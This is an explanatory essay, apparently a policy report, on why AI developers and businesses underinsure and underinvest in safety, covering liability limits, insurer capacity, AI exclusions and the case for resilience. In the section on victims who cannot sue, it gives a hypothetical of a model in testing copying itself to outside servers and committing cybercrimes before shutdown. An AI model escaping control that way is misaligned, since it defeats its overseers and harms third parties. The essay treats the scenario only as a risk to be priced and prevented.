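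Weil observes in Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more. If a developer has $300 billion to lose and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, halving that chance saves it an expected $150 million a year, but halving the harm to $500 billion saves it nothing, because it would still go bankrupt. So even a very rich developer that tries fairly hard to prevent a disaster may spend too little on containing one.

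If a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Weil therefore goes too far in claiming that judgments above a company's liquidation value, meaning what its assets would fetch if it closed, "deter nothing". The owners of a $300 billion company with a liquidation value of $30 billion would have good reason to avoid a $50 billion judgment, and might raise the money to pay it and keep the company alive. Liquidation value is a better guide to how much victims could collect than to how careful owners will be. It may be low for AI startups. Trout notes that most of their assets are intangible, such as algorithms and branding, and that California law lets their employees leave for competitors.

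Trout suspects that other incentives matter more than bankruptcy. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. This is a hunch, but several of the other incentives would affect even a company that could pay for all the harm it caused.

### Victims who cannot sue and governments that step in

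Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt strangers. Customers who fear being hurt can buy elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to be careful even without lawsuits, but strangers have no such influence. In one of Trout's examples, a model that is still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

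A lawsuit may not help them either, because they might be unable to prove negligence or to show which of many interacting AI systems caused the harm. Weil adds that the courts might not be working in the worst disasters. Some harms are also too indirect for liability law to cover. An Institute for Law & AI post argues, for example, that a lab could not sensibly be held liable for the consequences when its progress leads rivals to move faster and take less care.

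Suppose the victims of a $100 billion failure would win in court only one time in three. Even if the developer had enough money to pay every claim, the $20 million safeguard would then be worth about $17 million a year to the developer, which is less than the safeguard costs.

Charity hazard means protecting oneself less because one expects the government or donors to help after a disaster. A government will struggle to keep a promise not to rescue anyone if an important industry is collapsing or thousands of people need relief. Trout argues that AI increasingly fits this pattern, since its worst failures could require an emergency response and both US parties treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security. The government could rescue a developer indirectly by paying to contain the damage, helping the victims, or offering the company generous loans and contracts. If a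 rich developer expected the government to absorb $70 billion of a $100 billion loss, the safeguard would save it only $15 million a year.

There is little evidence that companies count on such help. Trout finds that the companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill seem to have received little charity, although they did rely on the government's emergency services. The interviews with uninsured homeowners described earlier also give little support to charity hazard. An AI disaster might lead to a public backlash and strict new rules instead of a rescue, and a developer that expects such punishment has less reason to count on being rescued.

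### Competition and the fear of running out of money

Competition encourages some kinds of safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a developer that fixes the problem can win business from its rivals. But preventing a 1 in 1,000 disaster that would mostly hurt strangers does little to attract customers, and it takes money and staff away from improving the product. Trout argues that competition for market share therefore pushes developers to neglect their rarest and worst risks.

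As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included work on biased AI, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey measures researchers' opinions, though, not what developers spend. Managers could also have rushed the tests and disbanded the team because they ignored small probabilities.

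Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt because its profits are too low or because an accident leaves it with huge damages. A company that mainly fears an accident may spend more on care than is efficient, to protect its future profits. One that mainly fears low profits spends even less than the judgment-proof argument predicts, because every dollar spent on safety brings it closer to bankruptcy.

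Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of failing commercially this year. Spending $20 million on the safeguard raises that chance to 10.1% and lowers the chance of a ruinous accident from 0.1% to 0.05%, so the startup becomes more likely to go bankrupt overall. Trout thinks many AI startups are in a similar position, because they lose a lot of money and depend on investors who could leave if growth slows.

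Studies of pollution support the link between weak finances and poor care. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 US companies that eventually declared bankruptcy. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded their permits' limits on water pollution 50% more often. Their compliance improved dramatically after they filed. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* reports that US companies had more spills when their cash flow was low, either that year or earlier. It also describes two natural experiments in which spills rose after companies' finances worsened and fell after they improved. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* finds that oil and gas companies pollute more intensively as they become more financially distressed.

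Judgment-proofness alone can't easily explain the recovery after filing, since declaring bankruptcy doesn't make a company richer. A shortage of cash is a more natural explanation, because bankruptcy lets a company stop paying many of its debts. That explanation would fit a startup running out of money better than it fits Alphabet. Pollution is also a routine problem that companies can observe and regulators can punish, so these studies are only indirect evidence about disasters that have never happened.

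### Research that rivals can copy, and a reputation they share

Some safety problems require new research, and most of the benefit may go to developers that didn't pay for it. Suppose a research program costs $200 million and would reduce expected losses by $100 million at each of five developers. It is worth $500 million to the industry but only $100 million to the developer that funds it, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Economists use the term "spillovers" for the benefits to the other four.

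Trout expects large spillovers in AI safety because ideas and algorithms are easier to copy than factories, and because fields such as the control of untrustworthy AI systems are so new that they still need basic research. But developers pay for some research that others can copy. They have extensively refined methods for training models on people's ratings of their answers, probably because these methods also make products more pleasant to use. Spillovers are more likely to hold back research that prevents disasters without improving the product. The evidence from other industries is sparse. One study found that companies invested more in pollution control where they had fewer competitors, but later work contradicted it.

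A shared reputation creates a similar problem. If one developer caused a disaster, the public might turn against all of them, as it turned against the US nuclear industry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Suppose the disaster reduced the combined value of five developers by $500 billion, spread evenly. The one that caused it would lose $100 billion and its rivals would lose the other $400 billion. Fear of a scandal still makes each developer more careful, but not as careful as the five would choose to be if they could decide together.

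### Managers who leave before the accident

The people who decide on safety spending may have less at stake than the company. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a manager who holds a post for four years has about a 0.4% chance of being there when it happens. Refusing the $20 million-a-year safeguard saves $80 million over that time, which can go toward higher profits or faster growth.

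Trout cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resisted safety spending that conflicted with profits. Trout also quotes the scholar John Downer, who argues that short tenures and the need to satisfy investors every quarter make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Both points fit a division head at a large technology company better than a founder who owns a large stake and plans to stay for decades. Founders have other reasons to neglect the risk, such as the optimism discussed earlier.

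### Better information or greater liability

Threshold neglect and weak incentives can lead to the same decision, but managers would respond differently to new information in each case. A manager who has been treating a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero should reconsider after a convincing study of the risk, provided that the company would bear the loss. The same study would change nothing at the company with $10 billion to lose, because that company already knew the odds and the safeguard costs four times what it saves the company. New information would matter there only if it showed that the yearly chance was above 1 in 250, which is the point at which the safeguard pays for itself for the company and ten times the chance that would justify it for society.

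Greater liability should affect a company that has calculated its exposure, but not one that treats the probability of a failure as zero. Even the first company will respond only if the additional liability increases what it could actually lose. Doubling the damages from $100 billion to $200 billion makes no difference to a company with $10 billion.

Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the cost of the harm, for near-misses, which are events that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the worked example, a disaster would leave victims with $90 billion in uncompensated harm, or an expected $90 million a year. Suppose the same weaknesses also cause a smaller accident about once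 in 100 years. Punitive damages of $9 billion for that accident would add $90 million a year to the company's expected costs. If the safeguard halves the chance of both accidents, it is now worth $50 million a year to the company, the same as to society.

This only works if smaller accidents come first. Weil accepts that liability has trouble with disasters that come without warning, and US law currently limits punitive damages tightly.

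Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, which would make developers jointly liable for any catastrophic damages that the company at fault could not pay. A startup with $10 billion would still have only $10 billion to lose, but its richer rivals would have a strong reason to monitor it.

This view explains less about why ordinary businesses that use AI underinsure. A retailer that can afford a $2 million loss will bear all of it, as will a company whose AI agent deletes the company's records. The largest AI developers reportedly struggle to buy as much cover as they would like, though they should have little interest in it if they expected to escape most of their losses. They may want it mainly for copyright suits and other claims they could not avoid paying.

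## The view that insurers will not sell the cover

Developers may hold little insurance because nobody will sell them enough. Anthropic warns in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026 that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover the harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Capacity is the amount that insurers are able and willing to cover. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also thinks insurers may lack the expertise. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

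A warning to investors doesn't prove that Anthropic tried to buy billions of dollars of cover and failed, but press reports about OpenAI also suggest that insurers will not sell such cover.

### What the largest developers can buy

*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, published in the Financial Times in October 2025, reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe from the multibillion-dollar claims it faced. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the $100 billion harm in the worked example.

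Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the newspaper that insurers "don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. Kalinich said insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Kalinich arranges such policies, so this testimony is informed. But Kalinich also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the source of many of the figures below, so the testimony and the paper are not independent evidence.

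Developers have turned to their own money instead. OpenAI discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself, but said it didn't have one. Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, although EconoFact notes that the exact share is unclear. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's prospectus discloses rising costs for insuring directors and officers against lawsuits. It also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

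A captive helps a company set money aside, but it doesn't spread the risk. If OpenAI put $5 billion into one, it would have that money ready for claims but would still bear the whole loss. That could work for a copyright settlement, but not for a $100 billion disaster.

### What makes a risk insurable

Severe AI failure differs in four ways from the risks insurers are most comfortable with, such as warehouse fires. Insurers have records of thousands of past fires, the danger changes slowly, fires rarely strike many warehouses at once, and even a bad year costs less than the capital insurers hold.

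Insurers have no claims history for AI failures that have not happened yet, and they may struggle to get the test results that could replace it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software. Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, points out that such restrictions keep the most capable models away from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them.

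The technology also changes during the life of a policy. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold over a typical one-year policy. Trout and colleagues note that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. New models can also make other insurance estimates out of date. After Mythos appeared, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society suggested that actuaries revisit their assumptions about how often cyberattacks succeed, especially where many businesses depend on the same supplier.

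Many businesses could also suffer AI losses at the same time, partly because three providers supply the models behind most deployments. Three cloud companies also supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, and a single court ruling could increase the liability of every business that uses AI. Trout and colleagues point out that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider, so an outage at one company wouldn't stop them all. A backup helps less when the faulty model keeps running and has already sent thousands of bad payments.

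Finally, the losses may be too large for private insurers to cover. Trout and colleagues expect them to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost up to about $50 billion and almost none for anything bigger. Ordinary software can already cause losses close to that size. A 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike is estimated to have cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

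### How the price rises

Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a limit of $100 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of paying out in full. The expected loss is $100,000 a year per policy. The insurer wants to keep its chance of ruin below 1 in 2,000 a year, and its investors expect a 10% annual return on their capital.

If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more claims in a year is only about 1 in 6,500, so the insurer can hold just enough capital for two claims, or $200 million. Holding that capital costs $20 million a year, or $200,000 per policy. Adding the expected loss of $100,000 gives a premium of $300,000, before any charge for staff.

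Now suppose the insurer still has a best estimate of 1 in 1,000 but cannot rule out 1 in 200. To be equally safe if the higher figure is right, it needs enough capital to pay four claims, and the premium rises to $500,000.

Correlation has a far larger effect. If all 100 customers use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $10 billion. That is more risk than it will accept, so it must hold the full $10 billion.

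| Situation | Capital needed | Yearly premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent and the chance is certain | $200 million | $300,000 |
| Failures are independent but the chance might be 1 in 200 | $400 million | $500,000 |
| All customers fail together and the chance is certain | $10 billion | $10.1 million |

Few buyers would pay $10.1 million a year to insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 million, so an insurer that had to charge this much might as well not offer the policy. Uncertainty about the probability raises the price by only two thirds, which would put off some buyers but would not destroy the market. The exact amounts depend on the numbers chosen for the example, but shared models seem to be a bigger obstacle than the missing loss record.

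### Insurers dislike unknown probabilities

A probability is ambiguous when nobody can say exactly what it is. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) asked three groups of professionals what prices they would set: actuaries, who calculate premiums; underwriters, who decide which risks to accept; and reinsurers, who sell insurance to insurers. In surveys of this kind, respondents usually price a hypothetical policy with a known chance of loss and a similar one with an unknown chance. All three groups were averse to ambiguity as well as to risk. They also seemed to set premiums with reference points in mind, such as the expected loss and the danger of insolvency.

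A later experiment in the United States, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, found that insurers also charged more to cover floods, hurricanes and house fires when the probability was ambiguous. It included cases where experts agreed only on a range and cases where they gave precise but conflicting figures. Severe AI failure involves both kinds of ambiguity, since some experts give wide ranges and others give confident estimates that differ enormously.

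Some of the extra charge makes sense for a company that has to stay solvent. *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that maximizes profit while keeping its chance of ruin acceptably low across a range of estimates. As in the example above, such an insurer often needs more capital when the estimates vary more, and it passes the cost on to buyers.

However, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, found an extra charge that is harder to justify. They asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the chance of a breakdown was ambiguous, even when the machines would all fail together, a case in which expected utility theory predicts no extra charge.

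Suppose the manufacturer sells two machines with the same unknown chance of failure, equally likely to be zero or 2 in 1,000. The average is 1 in 1,000. If the machines fail independently, the chance that both fail is 2 in a million, twice what it would be if the chance of each failing were known to be exactly 1 in 1,000, so an insurer can reasonably charge more. But if the machines always fail together, the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000 in either case, and the ambiguity doesn't change the odds. Customers who share an AI model are close to this second case.

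The actuaries' prices matched the procedures they said they used, and Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) similarly conclude that insurers seem to rely on simple rules of thumb when they add a charge for ambiguity. In another experiment, firms were more averse to ambiguity than consumers, and the aversion weakened as losses became more likely. If that holds for AI, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices will be widest for the rarest disasters.

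These studies all asked about hypothetical policies, and an underwriter with a sales target might be bolder. But insurers have also pulled back from real markets. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* cites ambiguity as one reason for the collapse of private pollution insurance and for the decision to share flood and nuclear risks with the government.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

A general liability policy pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. As companies adopted AI, these policies gave them "silent cover", meaning cover for AI losses that the policy neither mentions nor excludes. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 silent cover still made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers had not priced it, and many probably didn't know how much they had, because they never asked customers about their use of AI.

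Claims on many small policies can add up to a catastrophic loss for insurers. If a faulty model led to full claims on 50,000 policies with limits of $2 million each, insurers would owe $100 billion. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which an AI vision system on a production line could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, producing thousands of identical claims instead of one.

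Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, excludes claims "arising out of" generative AI, whether for physical injury, property damage, or what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

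The form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. This definition covers both a chatbot that drafts an email and an agent that moves money. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly the exclusion applies. If an engineer uses a chatbot to check a calculation for a balcony that later collapses, an insurer could argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI, and the engineer could reply that bad engineering caused them.

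W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. According to Allen, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages by April 2026. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but the approval rate doesn't show how many policies now contain one.

A business that loses its silent cover can look for a policy that explicitly covers AI. The standalone policies available in 2026 had limits of up to $50 million, and Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, since one such failure could hit many customers at once. This exclusion would help keep insurers solvent but leave buyers without cover for the most worrying cause of loss. It would also be hard to enforce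 without detailed records, because a customer's bad settings and a model's error can produce the same damage.

### The example of cyber insurance

Lyons recalls that about twenty years ago, insurers discovered that their standard policies covered hacking and data breaches they had never priced. They added exclusions and began to sell dedicated cyber policies. Semafor reports that insurers in the 2010s had little history to base prices on and suffered massive losses, then raised premiums, narrowed the cover and built better models. A surge of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, pushed prices up abruptly in 2020 and 2021.

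The cyber insurance market survived and now collects about $16 billion a year in premiums worldwide. A working market for AI cover could likewise develop after insurers' withdrawal. But cyber cover is still limited after two decades. Trout and colleagues report that insurance pays only 28% of an insured company's losses from an average breach, and that insurers pass about half of all cyber premiums on to reinsurers.

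Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with total limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data on incidents and agree on standards. They acknowledge that insurers in new markets tend to hoard data, because each hopes to price the risk better than its rivals. Several members of the group work for insurers, brokers or AI companies that would gain from a larger market. Even if the group is right, a $5 billion policy would cover only a twentieth of the harm in the worked example.

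### Who could pay for the largest losses

For larger losses, Trout and colleagues propose several layers of cover. Ordinary insurers would pay first, up to a limit, and other sources of money would cover the rest.

One source of cover is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. AI developers would insure each other and share the cost of a disaster at any one of them. Each member would then have a reason to inspect the others and help pay for safety research, which could make developers less likely to wait for a rival to fund it. US nuclear operators have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges safer plants lower premiums. An AI mutual would have far fewer members to spread its losses over. A disaster that turned the public against the whole industry could also leave the other developers short of money just when they had to pay.

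Catastrophe bonds are another source of capital. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it. They get it back when the bond expires unless a disaster happens first, in which case they lose some or all of it. These bonds bring in investors from outside the insurance industry, but they are expensive because the whole amount must be held in reserve, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many independent policies. They make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. Investors also know much less about a new model than its developer does, so they would want an expensive assessment or a high return before buying.

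The government provides the last layer of cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay for roughly the first $500 million of damage from a US nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. If a similar arrangement for AI had insurers pay the first $20 billion and five developers pledge $10 billion each, the government would pay $30 billion after a $100 billion disaster and $930 billion after a $1 trillion disaster.

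A promise that large could make developers careless. Trout and colleagues reply that the government would probably have to step in anyway, and that a formal promise lets it charge premiums and demand better security in return. The Price-Anderson system has made the government a modest profit. A free backstop would be riskier, and there is evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program, which is a subsidy, has led to moral hazard.

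### What a shortage of cover can explain

A shortage of insurance would not by itself explain a shortage of safeguards. The safeguard in the worked example pays for itself without insurance if the company would bear the loss. Being uninsured should, if anything, make such a company more careful, and some businesses seem to behave this way. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors.

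The best reply is that insurers also inspect for safety. An Institute for Law & AI post gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbors as well as its owner. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbors' protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Without insurers, AI companies lose the audits, discounts and shared research that might have made them safer. But the post also explains that this benefit arises when companies already have too little reason to take care. The lack of insurers leaves that problem unsolved, and the underlying cause is still the weak incentives described in the previous section.

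The shortage also explains underinsurance among developers better than among the businesses that use their models. A retailer facing a possible $2 million loss doesn't need billions of dollars of capacity, and a $50 million policy would be more than enough. If it hasn't bought one, it may have been put off by the price or the narrow terms, but it may also have never looked or believed it was already covered.

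The new exclusions offer a way to find out why businesses haven't bought separate AI cover. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want to buy back the cover they have lost. If businesses buy replacement policies soon after an exclusion takes effect, silent cover was probably the main reason they hadn't bought any before. If they can get a policy at a reasonable price but don't, inattention becomes a better explanation.

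### Are insurers too cautious?

The warranty experiment suggests that part of insurers' caution is bias, but it leaves out a sensible reason to charge extra for an ambiguous risk, the winner's curse. The insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk will usually win the customer, and its price will tend to be too low. The less anyone knows about the risk, the more the estimates will differ and the larger the safety margin each insurer needs. The early losses in cyber insurance show the danger of underpricing a new risk.

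Insurers have not been consistently cautious about AI. For several years they covered AI risks under ordinary policies without measuring them or charging for them, which looks more like the inattention psychologists find in homeowners than like excessive fear.

Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can judge a new and dangerous technology well. In the 1970s, with very little data, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude, making it far more accurate than the official estimate. However, the insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and a reactor changes little over decades.

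## The view that no shortfall has been shown

The explanations so far are based on the assumption that AI companies have too little protection. Few of these companies seem to have AI insurance, but a well-run company can have good reasons not to buy it. And nobody can show that a company has too few safeguards without some idea of how many would be enough.

### Why a large company may not need insurance

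A homeowner insures against fire because a fire could destroy most of what the owner has. A shareholder with small stakes in many companies is much less exposed to a disaster at any one of them. Mayers and Smith (1982) argued in *On the Corporate Demand for Insurance* that fear of risk therefore cannot explain why companies with many shareholders buy insurance.

Suppose an investor keeps 0.1% of their savings in a developer worth $300 billion. If the developer lost $100 billion, the investor would lose about 0.03% of their savings. In the worked example, insuring against that loss costs the developer $150 million a year and saves it an expected $100 million a year. Owners like this investor would together be paying a net $50 million a year to avoid a loss that each would barely notice.

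The 50% loading in this example is close to real prices. Gollier (2007), in *The determinants of the insurance demand by firms*, gives a common estimate that insurers need about 30% of their premiums to cover costs, which equals a loading of 43% of the expected loss. Gollier finds it puzzling that large companies buy any insurance at all.

The oil company BP adopted this reasoning in the early 1990s. Doherty and Smith (2020), in *Corporate Insurance Strategy*, a reprint of an article from that time, explain that most large oil companies insured against large losses and paid for small ones themselves. BP instead insured small losses, because insurers were better at assessing them and processing the claims. It paid for the largest losses itself, because insurers had little capacity to cover them and would have recovered any big payout by raising BP's later premiums. BP eventually bought only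 the insurance that laws or contracts required. According to *Lee Coppack discusses BP's approach to risk and insurance*, BP's insurance manager saw no point in transferring risk to a smaller and financially weaker company.

In 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling platform killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. Insurance Times reported that BP's captive insurer would pay at most $700 million, while BP set up a $20 billion fund for claims. BP's shares had lost almost half their value by June, but the company survived and paid, as it had assumed it could when it chose to bear large losses itself. Alphabet or Microsoft could defend going without AI insurance in the same way. The explosion also shows that a company can make reasonable decisions about insurance and still have a terrible accident.

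### When insurance still pays

Insurance can be worth its price if an uninsured disaster would cost the owners more than the direct loss. In the worked example, the premium exceeds the expected loss by $50 million a year. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, full insurance would break even only if the disaster cost the owners $50 billion beyond the $100 billion direct loss.

Some of that extra cost could come from canceled projects. Gollier cites an estimate that companies cut investment by about 35 cents for every dollar they suddenly lose, because raising new money is expensive. A $100 billion loss would then cancel $35 billion of investment. If those projects were worth one and a half times their cost, the owners would lose another $17.5 billion, about a third of the extra cost needed. A fast-growing developer with exceptionally profitable projects could lose more.

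Bankruptcy adds legal fees and may put people who know less about the business in control. Lenders bear these costs because the shares are worthless by then. But lenders who expect this charge more interest in advance, so a company that insures may be able to borrow more cheaply. Taxes can also favor insurance, because a company can deduct its premiums from its taxable profits every year, whereas an enormous loss may exceed the profits available to offset it.

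Other companies buy insurance for the services that come with it. Seigfreid, in *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*, lists claims handling and the monitoring of managers, who might otherwise postpone necessary spending until after they retire. Goldberg (2009), in *The Devil Made Me Do It*, adds that customers, landlords and lenders often require companies to have insurance.

Companies' actual behavior fits the theory only partly. Main's *Business Insurance and Large, Widely-Held Corporations* reports a survey in which 55% of 189 large US corporations said they insured more than three quarters of their insurable risks, far more than the simplest version of the theory predicts. A later study of large US companies, *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, found that those with stronger finances bought less property insurance, and that this effect was larger for terrorism insurance. Terrorism is rare and severe,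 so this is some evidence that companies rely on their own funds for the kind of risk at issue here.

The theory applies much less to a small business whose owner has most of their wealth in it, or to a founder whose fortune consists of shares in one AI developer. It also covers only the interests of shareholders, and victims would still want someone to be able to pay them.

The theory also doesn't justify skipping safeguards. Diversified shareholders can ignore swings in one company's profits, but they still care about its average profits. If the company would bear the loss, a safeguard that pays for itself makes them richer. They have another reason to want it if an AI catastrophe would also damage the other companies they own.

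### The break-even probability

The safeguard looks worthwhile because the worked example assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. If a safeguard costs *C* a year and removes a fraction *r* of the annual probability *p* of a harm *H*, it reduces expected harm by *p* × *r* × *H* a year. Society gains from it only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *H*). In the example, that threshold is $20 million divided by half of $100 billion, or 1 in 2,500 a year.

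| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm the safeguard prevents each year | Society's yearly gain after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $500 million | $480 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 2,500 | $20 million | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | –$15 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 million | –$19.5 million |

The safeguard's effectiveness matters just as much. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 500.

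In the 1970s, insurers and the US government disagreed fiftyfold about nuclear accidents, even though engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands advanced AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that estimates of AI risk have no solid foundation. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their figures often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that cost-benefit analysis based on such estimates is not viable for AI policy.

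One reply is that wrongly refusing a safeguard can cost far more than wrongly buying one. Buying the safeguard when the risk is zero wastes $20 million a year, while refusing it when the true risk is 1 in 100 costs society an expected $480 million. The expected costs of the two mistakes are equal if there is a 4% chance that the risk is 1 in 100 and a 96% chance that it is zero.

This is a good argument for cheap safeguards that work against several kinds of failure. It is less convincing when applied to every disaster someone can imagine, because a company could receive hundreds of such proposals and could not pay for them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object that the 4% is as baseless as any other estimate. They prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

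### Spending too much out of fear

If nobody knows the odds, companies and governments could also protect themselves too much. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that people who picture a dreadful outcome ignore how likely it is. In an experiment they describe, people imagined facing a painful electric shock. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, people would pay about 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

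Sunstein and Zeckhauser then asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the question described the cancer plainly, students at Harvard offered an average of $241 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk and $59 to eliminate a 1 in 1 million risk. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $250 and $211. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern matches the shock experiment.

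People could also overreact to AI catastrophes, because these are easy to describe in frightening terms. Sunstein and Zeckhauser believe that companies overreact too, partly because they answer to frightened people and partly because managers get credit for visible action. Their experiments tested only individuals, although companies do seem to overreact to nearby hurricanes.

These experiments show that fear makes people insensitive to probability, which can lead to too little spending as well as too much. Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance could mean paying far too much for the first or far too little for the second. A frightened board might also overspend on AI safety while another that had never discussed the subject spent nothing.

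Some precautions do harm. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that burdensome airport security could cause deaths by persuading travelers to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that attempts to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it could also do harm.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan do not think AI is safe, and they expect it to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a transformative technology, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit the pace of its effects. They favor many kinds of defense, not only alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They consider resilience the most neglected defense and want to make it central.

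*AI as Normal Technology* borrows a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm." In practice, this means preparing so that an accident or attack does less damage. A terrorist who gets advice from an AI model still needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill to make a biological weapon. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes an attack harder whichever model the terrorist used, if any.

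The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, draws a lesson from the automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became core tools for defenders, who often had better access to the systems they were testing. The essay acknowledges that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. To prepare for AI, it recommends testing the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who find flaws in them.

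The alternative is to restrict who can get powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan think this can help, but only for a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best. Restrictions would also create a single point of failure. If a model leaked or training became much cheaper, a society that had relied on restrictions would be badly prepared.

Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of enabling an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. If one of them adopts the safeguard, the expected damage to society falls by $50 million a year. A program that halves the damage from these attacks reduces expected damage by about $250 million a year, and it also works against attackers who use another developer's model.

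But a developer has as little reason to pay for such a program as for safety research that its rivals can copy. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this leads to systematic underinvestment, because the benefits of preparing society are widely shared while the costs fall on a few. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has also done little, since resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Their argument therefore gives reason to doubt that developers' own safeguards are the best place to spend more money, but not to think that society is adequately protected.

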